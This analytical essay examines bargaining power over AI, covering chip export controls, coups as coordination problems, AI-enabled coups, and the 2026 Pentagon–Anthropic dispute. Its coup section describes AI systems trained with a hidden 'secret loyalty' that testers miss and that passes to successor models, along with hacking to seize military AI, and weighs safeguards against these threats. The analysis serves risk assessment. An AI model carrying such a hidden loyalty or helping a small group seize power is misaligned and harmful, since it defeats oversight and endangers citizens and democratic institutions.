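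How long a shortage lasts matters more than the fact that there is one. Turbine makers can charge high prices while their order books are full, but several companies make turbines and all of them can expand. ASML's position should last much longer. But even a short-lived chokepoint can be valuable in AI, because a company that loses two years may never catch up.

### What the United States and China can deny each other

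China can produce few advanced AI chips of its own. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its output at 1 to 4 per cent of the American level in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026, although factories in Taiwan make most of the chips counted as American. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries.

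A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that route. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government believes chips are diverted from there to China. US-based companies operating in those countries are mostly exempt.

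Despite such rules, restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about ten times the power of the first phase of OpenAI's large data centre in Abilene, Texas.

The rules also hurt business on the side that imposes them. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Every Chinese company that cannot buy or rent from abroad becomes a customer for Chinese chipmakers. SMIC had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of strong demand at home. Denial therefore works best where the other side will need a long time to build a replacement, which is why restrictions on chipmaking tools matter so much. The Netherlands does not let ASML sell EUV machines to China, though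 ASML could still sell some older models there in 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025).

China can withhold materials and parts. It refines about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips and power electronics, according to Candelon and colleagues, and it makes many parts for the transformers that American data centres are waiting for. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban about a year later. Other countries could extract gallium as a by-product of making aluminium, but they mostly stopped because China sold it so cheaply. A long ban would give them a reason to start again, so China probably gains more from threatening a ban than from keeping one in place for years.

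China also generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. This gives China little to withhold from the United States, since it can't export much electricity there. But China could expand its computing capacity quickly if it solved its chip problem, which makes the American threat to withhold chips less durable.

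### What other countries can deny

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could together halt the American build-out, because the United States cannot quickly replace their tools, chips, memory and materials. They are unlikely to try, because the Dutch company ASML needs its Californian light source, Taiwan relies on American weapons, and all four countries sell a great deal to American customers. Their bargaining power depends on who would lose more if talks failed and whether anyone would believe a threat to cut off supplies. Smaller threats are more plausible. For example, the Netherlands could delay a few deliveries to get better terms on something else.

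Most countries have no such chokepoint. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes a choice between "dependency and weakness", in which they either rely on American or Chinese AI or do without the best systems. In Wossnig's simulation, a country that depends on imported AI pays licence fees abroad every year, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70 per cent of its capital. This result depends on the assumption that AI owners can keep charging an eighth of output, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it forecasts what will happen.

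In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed a way to improve these terms. A country would let an AI company build data centres quickly on its territory. In return, the company would guarantee "access parity", meaning any model on sale to American businesses would also be on sale in that country.

Leicht favours making such deals with companies rather than with Washington, because governments can bring unrelated disputes into the negotiations. A technology agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom ran into trouble when the Americans brought food standards into the talks. A company with billions of dollars invested in a country would also have its own reason to lobby Washington against cutting that country off.

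In normal times, keeping the promise would demand very little of the company, since it wants foreign customers anyway. In return for its offer, the country gets a kind of insurance. That offer could be worth a lot to the company. If the figures for a 100-megawatt data centre scale up, getting a gigawatt of computing a year earlier is worth about $5 billion.

Being early is difficult. Leicht thinks a country would have to deliver a big data centre in 18 to 24 months. Of the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied, only the UAE and the United States typically manage this, and the UAE estimate doesn't account for the war in which Iran struck two Amazon data centres there in March 2026. Countries also compete with one another. If Canada, Finland and India can all offer a gigawatt on similar terms, the company can play them off against each other.

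The host gains bargaining power once the data centre is built, because the company cannot easily move it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a group of such hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and suggest that even a small share of the world's computing would give them influence if they could credibly threaten to switch it off. But oil is useful to anyone who can refine it, whereas a host that seized a data centre might not get the models along with the chips, and would need new chips within three to six years.

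Access parity also guarantees little when the US government is most concerned about security. At the time of the interview, nobody could use Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, because of such concerns. Leicht correctly pointed out that this did not violate parity, since Americans had no access either. For models that the United States shares only with trusted organisations, Leicht thinks a country would also need to meet American security standards.

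The more ambitious alternative is for allied countries to build a leading model of their own. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, which rich democracies could afford together, and expects it to rise by about $100 billion for every six months they wait. The United States could block chip sales or impose tariffs. The summary accompanying the interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (80000_Hours, 2026), suggests that the allies would have to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips in response. But South Korea might prefer a separate deal with Washington, and Leicht doubts that the project will happen.

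AMC Insights (2026) gives a more optimistic view of allies training a leading model together. Until recently, training such a model required a huge number of chips in one place and more electricity than any single European site could supply. New techniques let data centres in different countries share a training run, so allies could pool their electricity. By Leicht's estimate, they would still need about three million of Nvidia's advanced chips, and the US government can block their sale.

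## Force, and rulers' need for people to apply it

The US government can stop a sale of chips because it can fine or imprison anyone who makes it. Force can win good terms through threats, as in the example of Ada and Ben, but it also determines whether everyone else can refuse an offer. A mechanic can turn down £5 an hour only if nobody can force him to work at gunpoint, and the owner of the garage can turn down a low bid only if the bidder can't seize the building.

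### What force can take

Force can be used to seize, deter or protect. An army might invade a neighbour to seize its oil field. The neighbour might deter the invasion by threatening to bomb the invader's ports, or protect the field with mines and air defences, which work even against an invader who is willing to lose a port. A country can be good at one of these and bad at the others. For example, nuclear missiles deter well but cannot capture an oil field in working order. Someone who can seize an asset doesn't need to bargain with its owner, unless the owner can deter or protect against the seizure and so keep refusing to hand it over.

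Skill and cooperation are harder to take by force than gold or grain, which are worth about as much to a thief as to their owner. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, because Germany had fallen behind with its reparations. Miners and railway workers refused to work for the occupiers, and for months France got less coal than Germany had been delivering before the occupation. The resistance ended that September, after the cost of supporting the strikers had helped to ruin the German currency. France got its coal by force, but slowly and at great expense.

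Thieves can also gain more over several years by taking only part of what their victims produce. Suppose a farm yields £100 a year as long as the farmer keeps at least £50 for food and seed. A gang that takes everything gets £100 once, while a gang that takes £40 a year has £120 by the third year, but only if it stays, keeps other gangs away and leaves the farmer some reason to plant.

Advanced AI could make skill easier to seize. A captured engineer can work slowly or make deliberate mistakes, but a stolen copy of a model may work as well for the thief as for its owner, if the thief has the chips to run it.

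### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected Rome's emperors, murdered the emperor and sold the throne to Didius Julianus, the highest bidder, for 25,000 sesterces per guard. They could charge so much because nobody could rule in Rome without them. But the frontier armies had no share in the deal, and one of them marched on the city. Julianus was killed about nine weeks after he bought the throne.

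A ruler can usually replace a single soldier who refuses. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. China's leaders imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the order.

Replacing many people at once is much harder. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out, and many soldiers held back. Of the 300 members, 190 got in and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court, which removed him the following April, gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had done as little as they could.

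Officials can refuse as well. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as head of government. The army would not fight them, so the elected ministers fled. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days.

### Coups as coordination problems

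A coup is an attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to take over the government by force or the threat of it. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Singh argues that each soldier mainly wants to be on the side that most of the others will join. He rejects the views that a coup is a small battle that the stronger side wins or a violent election among the officers.

The numbers below show how good or bad each outcome would be for a captain whose company is too small to affect the result.

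| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Captain joins | +10 (promotion) | −50 (prison) |
| Captain stays out | −10 (dismissal) | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, joining is worth 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) on average and staying out is worth −10*p*. Joining is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, whatever the captain thinks of the government.

Suppose the army has ten battalions and the coup needs six. Each battalion will join if it expects the others to join, and will stay in barracks if it expects them to stay, even if it hates the government. If the captain thinks each battalion has an even chance of joining and decides independently, the chance of getting at least six is 38 per cent, so the captain stays out. A broadcast claiming that most commanders have already joined may therefore become true because commanders believe it.

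Singh tested the theory on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Coups led by senior generals succeeded more often than those led by lower ranks, which fits the theory because generals are better placed to persuade others that the outcome is settled. Many of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, but his supporters convinced the public and the army that the coup was failing. The plotters began to doubt that their own soldiers would obey, and called off the attack on parliament.

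The historian Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of this but objects that Singh leaves too little room for ideology and civilians. German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 lost their support once word spread that he was alive, because both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would go on obeying him. In Japan in 1936, some senior generals were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. In 2016, Turkish plotters seized a television station, in line with Singh's theory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

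The first two cases can fit Singh's theory, because a shared belief, such as that the emperor's word is final, lets each officer predict what the others will do. But this explanation gives ideology a large role, which Singh denies in his stronger statements. Turkey and the Kapp affair are harder to reconcile with his claim that civilians hardly matter.

Failed coups also discourage new attempts. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), officers who have seen a government survive know that it is fairly strong. They may then never rebel, however unhappy they become, because none of them expects the others to. A similar effect may help explain why old democracies almost never have coups.

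### Mass armies and political rights

The number of soldiers rulers need has changed with technology. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, and Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains could supply millions of men, and the telegraph let commanders direct them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines how far these changes in technology explain the growth of armies, using records of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000.

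The average army in wartime grew from about 180,000 soldiers in the eighteenth century to 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. The clearest jump came after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. Armies were about 2 million larger after that date, and the share of the population under arms was two percentage points higher. Both figures fell after 1970, around the time accurate cruise missiles arrived. Armies did not jump in size after the French Revolution of 1789, although many scholars credit it with creating the mass army by teaching people to fight for their nation.

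The rise is better established than the fall, because great powers fought few wars after 1970. Countries with more railway track also mobilised more people, even after allowing for differences in population, income and type of government. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments planning for war mostly took over existing lines and influenced where new ones went, without building more, which makes it less likely that war planning explains the link.

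Until the late nineteenth century, better-off men in much of Europe could get out of military service or pay someone to take their place. Once armies grew to millions, they had to include these men too. Many people have argued that needing so many soldiers gave ordinary men bargaining power, since a government that asks nearly everyone to risk death has to offer something in return. The idea goes back at least to a fifth-century BC text on Athens.

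The evidence that rulers extend the vote when they need soldiers is mixed. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, around two in five of whom had lacked it, and let men who had served in the war vote at 19. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight in Vietnam was old enough to vote. But Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 and held no national elections until 1906. France gave all men the vote in 1848, before armies relied on railways. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet most of those in the South could not vote until 1965.

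It is also hard to tell whether military service led to rights or rights led to service, because people who already have rights may be more willing to fight. Rulers may also give soldiers something other than a vote. China's Communists raised a huge army in the 1940s while redistributing landlords' fields to peasants, but did not hold free elections afterwards. Conscription probably helped some groups win the vote sooner, especially where they were already campaigning for it, but it was neither necessary nor enough for them to win it.

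Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away people's right to vote afterwards. But both countries still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, so this is little evidence of how a government would treat people it did not need for anything.

### How AI could replace the people a coup requires

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the protection that comes from soldiers and officials being able to refuse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

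1. Seizing power over a state has required many people to cooperate.
2. AI systems may become able to do those people's work, from fighting and policing to planning and administration.
3. A small group could gain control of the systems.
4. That group could then seize power with little or no help from anyone else, even in an established democracy.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how a group might get such control. A government could have its military AI trained to obey the head of state instead of the law. A developer could give its systems a secret loyalty. Testers might miss it, and the systems could pass it on when they help build their successors. A company or country far ahead in hacking could take over or disable many military systems at once.

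The machines would not have to replace every soldier. If four of the ten battalions in the earlier example consist of machines that obey the plotters, the plotters need only two of the other six. If each of those six still has a 50 per cent chance of joining, the coup's chance of success rises from 38 to 89 per cent. That is well above the 71 per cent at which the captain does better to join, and other officers who make the same calculation will join too. Automating less than half of the army is therefore enough to make nearly every officer support a coup that none would have supported before, even though their opinions of the government have not changed.

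### How much of the work machines can do

Armed forces still consist mostly of people. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft bill, would set aside more than $116 billion for the pay and upkeep of active-duty soldiers, sailors and marines. The Pentagon is only now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The journalist Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to start work by October 2027 and that the plan includes new career fields for robotics specialists.

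How far automation has gone is hard to measure, partly because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The number of people needed to operate the weapons matters more here than whether they count as autonomous. If every drone needs its own pilot, 10,000 drones need 10,000 pilots, and any plot that relies on them will probably leak. If one person can supervise a hundred drones, the same 10,000 drones need only 100 people, and a plotter could choose all of them for their loyalty.

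Policing may need fewer people sooner. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees, plus many informers, in a country of 16 million. Software can now search camera footage, messages and bank records with far fewer staff, although people still have to make the arrests. At least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance in 2019, according to figures in *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*.

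The same essay accepts that autonomous forces will still need maintenance, supplies and organisation. These needs are large. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that American operations in 2026 exposed low stocks of munitions and too little industrial capacity to refill them. Mechanics and munitions workers could therefore halt an automated army, given time.

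But a coup is quick. Yoon's martial law lasted six hours and Kapp's government four days, and a drone serviced last week will fly today. Dependence on supply is therefore better protection against a long war, or a regime that has to govern for years, than against a coup. By the time the mechanics went on strike, the plotters might control the police, the banks and the food supply, and might have persuaded the mechanics that resistance was hopeless.

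So the second premise is not yet true of any large army, and a leader who tried to take over the United States today would need help from a great many people. But the danger begins well before machines can do everything, because the number of people a plotter needs can fall a long way without reaching zero.

### Who the machines obey

The third premise depends more on institutions than on technology. In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved draft rules for military AI, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it chose its targets. They would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. They would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Pentagon policy already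 uses without clearly defining it.

These rules deal mainly with weapons that malfunction or hit the wrong target. They do less to stop a general who has full control of the weapons and wants to surround parliament, because that operation would involve plenty of human judgement. The records could help convict the general afterwards, if the courts were still independent.

One way to reduce the risk of a coup is to build military AI that refuses illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to do. This could make a country safer than it is with only human troops. Suppose a coup needs six of an army's ten battalions, and four of the ten are mach ​battalions that would refuse to join. The plotters would then need all six human battalions. If each has an independent 50% chance of joining, the chance that all six do is 1 in 64.

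An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders may have to decide while the law is still in dispute. Yoon was South Korea's lawful president, the constitution allows martial law, and the court took four months to rule against him. An AI that refused every doubtful order could also leave an elected government defenceless against a real uprising. Some rules would be fairly easy to apply, such as never stopping a legislature from meeting, and they would have covered the most important orders in Seoul. But such refusals are only as reliable as the AI's training, and anyone who can retrain the system can remove them. Testing would also have to be good enough to find secret loyalties.

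Another remedy is to require several people's approval before anyone can retrain military AI or send it into a capital city. Suppose three officials must agree, and each has a one in five chance of going along with a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all three do is 1 in 125. But if the president can dismiss them and appoint friends, requiring three signatures adds very little protection. The approvers would need different employers, or at least jobs that no single person could take away. Emergency powers can undo such arrangements. For example, Vincent reports that, under the memo on the new drone command, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the needed legislation. Such a provision is normal for a ministry in a hurry, but a safeguard against coups would have to keep working when authority is delegated this way.

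Neither remedy helps much against a hacker who takes over the whole force. To guard against that, a country could divide its machines among separate commands and buy their AI from different developers, so that no single break-in or hidden loyalty would affect all of them. Rulers afraid of their own armies have long kept rival forces for a similar reason. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, explains that rival forces make a coup harder to attempt but weaken the military, because they divert resources from the regular army and make it harder for units to work together. A government that fears a foreign attack may therefore prefer a single command, and the Pentagon is moving towards one for its drones.

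Rival forces can also unite against the ruler or fight each other. Sudan's ruler Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to the army. In 2019 the two combined to overthrow him, and in 2023 they went to war with each other.

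## How labour, knowledge, capital and force depend on one another

The Rapid Support Forces could turn on Bashir partly because they had their own money. In 2017 they took over gold mines at Jebel Amer in Darfur, and a company owned by their commander's family sold gold abroad. The fighters no longer depended entirely on a budget that Bashir controlled, but they still needed miners to dig the gold and dealers in Dubai to buy it.

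| Capability | What it needs from the other three |
|---|---|
| Labour | Tools and workplaces, skill, and protection from anyone who would seize its pay |
| Knowledge | Equipment to put it to use, people or machines to carry it out, and courts that punish theft of secrets |
| Capital | People to build and run it, know-how, and protection from thieves and armies |
| Force | Weapons and fuel, recruits, and the engineering and intelligence to use them well |

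In September 1940 a British mission took the cavity magnetron, which made radar small enough to fit in an aircraft, to Washington. British scientists had developed the device, but Britain lacked the factories to make enough of them during the war, so the mission handed over the design without first getting anything in return. Force also depends on industry. Germany built more aircraft in 1944 than in any earlier year, but many of them stayed on the ground because Allied bombing of its fuel plants cut monthly output of aviation fuel from about 175,000 tons in April to about 5,000 in September.

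### Needing something and being able to buy it

Germany's need for fuel was a weakness because by then almost nobody else could sell it any. A taxi firm needs fuel just as badly, but it can choose between filling stations, so no single station has much bargaining power over it. The table therefore shows who needs what, but not who can demand a lot in return for supplying it.

Force is the hardest of the four to buy safely. Suppose a mine owner keeps £50 million of gold in a vault and pays ten guards £40,000 a year each. If the guards stole the gold and split it equally, each would have 125 years' pay. Some guards are honest, but the owner also relies on the police to pursue any who steal. The police answer to the state, and the owner cannot switch to a competing state because the mine cannot be moved.

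Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when armed agents arrested him in October 2003. By the end of 2004, a state oil company owned the main production business of his firm, Yukos. He could afford all the lawyers and guards he wanted, but no private guards could have held off the Russian state.

### Michael Mann's four sources of power

In *The Sources of Social Power* (first volume 1986), the sociologist Michael Mann divided power into ideological, economic, military and political. Each works through its own organisations, such as churches, markets, armies and states. Mann did not think that any one of them ultimately determines the others. A person with a great deal of one may have little of another. For example, Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money seeking the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, but the only contest he won was in American Samoa.

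One kind of power can convert well into another but badly in the other direction. In 1076 Pope Gregory VII excommunicated the German king, Henry IV, and released Henry's subjects from their oaths to him. Gregory had no army to match Henry's, but German nobles began planning to replace their king. In January 1077 Henry went to Gregory at the castle of Canossa and, by Gregory's account, waited barefoot outside for three days to be forgiven. Seven years later Henry took Rome by force and installed a pope of his own. Much of Europe never accepted that pope, because an army has trouble making people believe that the man it installs is legitimate.

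What Mann called economic power combines labour, capital and much practical knowledge, and what he called military power is close to force. Political power, by which he meant a state's central regulation of its territory, draws on all four capabilities. A tax office, for example, needs clerks, records and computers, and the police when people refuse to pay. Ideological power fits the four capabilities least well, because Gregory's hold over the German nobles was not a skill or a fact that somebody else could have copied.

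Separating labour from capital helps in studying automation, because a machine can replace workers while enriching its owner. Mann's categories are better at explaining obedience. The Japanese generals who turned against the rebels in 1936 did so because of the authority the emperor's word held for them. Nobody could have predicted their decision by counting troops or factories.

Each kind of power can achieve less when it is hard to convert into the others, and advanced AI could remove some of these limits. A billionaire who wants a thousand loyal guards has to find them and keep them loyal. If armed robots were for sale, the billionaire would mainly have to pay for them and overcome any legal barriers.

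### One output and four holders

Suppose four actors in a small country each control all of one capability, and together they can produce 100 a year. If any one of them stays away, the others produce nothing. In the Shapley calculation, whoever joins last adds the whole 100. Each actor joins last in a quarter of the possible orders, so each gets 25.

Now suppose AI lets the owner of capital replace both labour and knowledge. The owner and the people who provide force can produce 100 between them, so each side gets 50. If machines can also provide the force, the owner needs nobody else and gets all 100.

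Change may come more gradually. Suppose capital and force can produce 80 on their own, and labour raises this to 100. Labour adds 20 only if it joins after both of the others, which happens in a third of the possible orders of joining. It therefore gets a third of 20, or about 6.7, although output would fall by a fifth without it.

| What production requires | Labour | Knowledge | Capital | Force |
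|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Capital and force, with labour adding a fifth of the total | 6.7 | 0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Capital and force only | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Capital only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

These figures assume that each capability has a single holder, that the total stays the same, and that nobody can rob anybody else.

Total output would probably grow. If AI raises it tenfold to 1,000, and capital and force can make 800 of that without labour, labour gets about 67. That is more than the 25 it got when everyone needed it, although its share has fallen from 25% to about 7%. A group whose share is zero would still get nothing, however much output grew.

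The army gets a larger share if it can seize the owner's machines. Suppose the two can still make 100 together, but if talks fail, the army can take the machines and get 30 from them, leaving the owner with nothing. If they split the other 70 equally, the army gets 65 and the owner 35. Workers can reduce what the army would get without a deal by refusing to run what it has seized, as Ruhr miners did under French and Belgian occupation in 1923. But if the machines could run without workers for anyone with the password, the army could get close to 100 without a deal. It could then take over the owner's capital, which is roughly what happened to the Russian oil company Yukos.

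Capital may also belong to several owners who need one another. If production needs chips, electricity and robots, and three different companies own them, each company gets a third of the 100. Rivalry between owners can help workers. Suppose two owners each have their own machines and guards and can make 80 alone. A united group of workers can add 20 to either owner's output, but not to both. With a single owner, the workers would get only 10, but two owners will bid for them until they get the whole 20.

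The result depends too much on how one counts the holders. If labour and knowledge unite while production still requires all four capabilities, only three parties remain, and the pair's joint share falls from 50 to 33, an oddity the economist John Harsanyi pointed out. The pair loses because merging turns two vetoes into one. Liam and Lena gained by uniting because they had been undercutting each other, but labour and knowledge don't compete. Few real unions would expect to lose by joining forces, so the equal quarters are at best a rough guide.

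### When one step still needs people

In May 1974 loyalist workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government in which unionists and nationalists shared power. Paramilitaries blocked roads and frightened many people into staying at home, but the strikers' greatest leverage came from power station workers, who gradually cut the electricity supply. The British army did not have the skills to run the stations by itself, and the government fell after two weeks.

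A few workers can stop an economy if nobody can replace them quickly. If AI did 99 of the 100 steps in generating electricity and a united group of people did the last one, there would still be no electricity without them. Their Shapley value would be half of the output, the same as if they did fifty of the steps. So people's bargaining power need not fall in proportion to the amount of work they do.

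The workers would find it hard to keep charging that much, though. If they take 50 a year and the owner could automate the last step for 120, the machine would pay for itself in less than three years. Ignoring interest, an owner who plans ten years ahead would pay the workers at most 12 a year more than the machine costs to run. Workers at such a step have the most power when automating it would be slow or very expensive, and they weaken their position if they ask for so much that the owner has reason to automate.

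The number of people at the step matters too. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 military strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the software, so the comparison may be flattering. Suppose each planner has an independent 1 in 20 chance of objecting to an operation. The chance of at least one objection is then 92 per cent with 50 planners and 5 per cent with one. If a lone planner does object, the commander has only one person to replace.

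### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The example also assumed that the owner of the machines has the knowledge to run them. In practice, another company may control the model that runs them. In 2026 the US Department of Defense had a dispute with one of its main suppliers over such control.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

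On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk" and stop anyone affiliated with the department from partnering with it, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, though agencies such as the Department of Defense had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

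The department excluded Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each exclusion in a separate court. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other exclusion by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), so the department can keep Claude out of its work for now. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

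Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract or supply new models, but it could not take back the models it had already delivered. It could not see how the department used them, change them or switch them off. Its two bans were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. Withholding new models would have hurt the department only slowly, as the old ones became outdated.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war, but the government later retreated from this claim. The appeals court majority worried instead that the company "might manipulate Claude's design". A developer can shape a model before delivering it. The California court saw no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage a model, and noted that the department tests each one before using it.

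Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more practically for the Pentagon that commanders face uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic had expected the department to ask permission for any exception it wanted during an operation. An army has good reason to avoid a supplier with those terms. The California court agreed that the department could choose any supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another.

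The Pentagon could withhold its own agreement with Anthropic, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. It could do more damage by driving away other customers, and Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Like Ada's threat to destroy Ben's £10, Hegseth's order left the other side worse off if talks failed. Government lawyers later narrowed the threat by telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

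The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take what Anthropic would not sell. The court pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that its maker was a danger.

The Pentagon did have "many other vendors", as Hegseth told Anthropic, but replacing Claude took time. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael admitted relying on a single model had been a mistake, and said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). It replaced them with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and with open-weight models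 such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

Sankar said that the change had no operational impact, and Michael said that military users preferred the newer version of ChatGPT. Both had reasons to play down the disruption. When the dispute began, Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out, which suggests that the military could not yet manage without Claude.

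The glove game gives a rough idea of how much the alternatives mattered. A sole supplier of models would get half of what it and the Pentagon could achieve together. If four companies offered equally good models and the Pentagon needed only one, each company's Shapley value would fall to a twentieth of that total. But the models are not always equally good. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had just called Anthropic a security risk, began using Mythos in April, a new model that Anthropic had introduced for cyber defence.

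Anthropic could turn to its commercial customers and the courts. A company that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. Anthropic's position would have been stronger still if its competitors had insisted on the same two bans, because the Pentagon would then have had to accept them, rely on open models or try compulsion. Instead, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they acted in a personal capacity and did not stop work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the appeals court's decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If Anthropic is right, the next developer to object will have more trouble finding others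 to join it.

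## Whether citizens keep political power when they are no longer needed

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had something the Pentagon wanted. Citizens have a weaker form of the same protection. A government can ignore almost any one of them, but it needs most of them to work and pay taxes, and it may need many of them to fight. If machines could do all this, it might have less reason to care what citizens want. The argument has four steps:

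1. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need their work, taxes and military service.
2. Advanced AI removes that need.
3. Rights and public services weaken when the need behind them goes.
4. So most people lose political power.

Political power here means the ability to affect what a government does, for example by voting, striking or protesting. People could lose it and still live comfortably on state payments. The argument also depends on how much of governments' good treatment of people comes from needing them. If need is only a small part of the reason, no longer being needed may do people little harm.

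### Two versions of the argument

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse by their citizens than countries with more varied economies. A state that earns its income from oil needs people to get the oil to port, but it gains little by educating everyone else. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their income from AI to lose interest in people in the same way. They think AI will have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need people to run their armies and ministries, and have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

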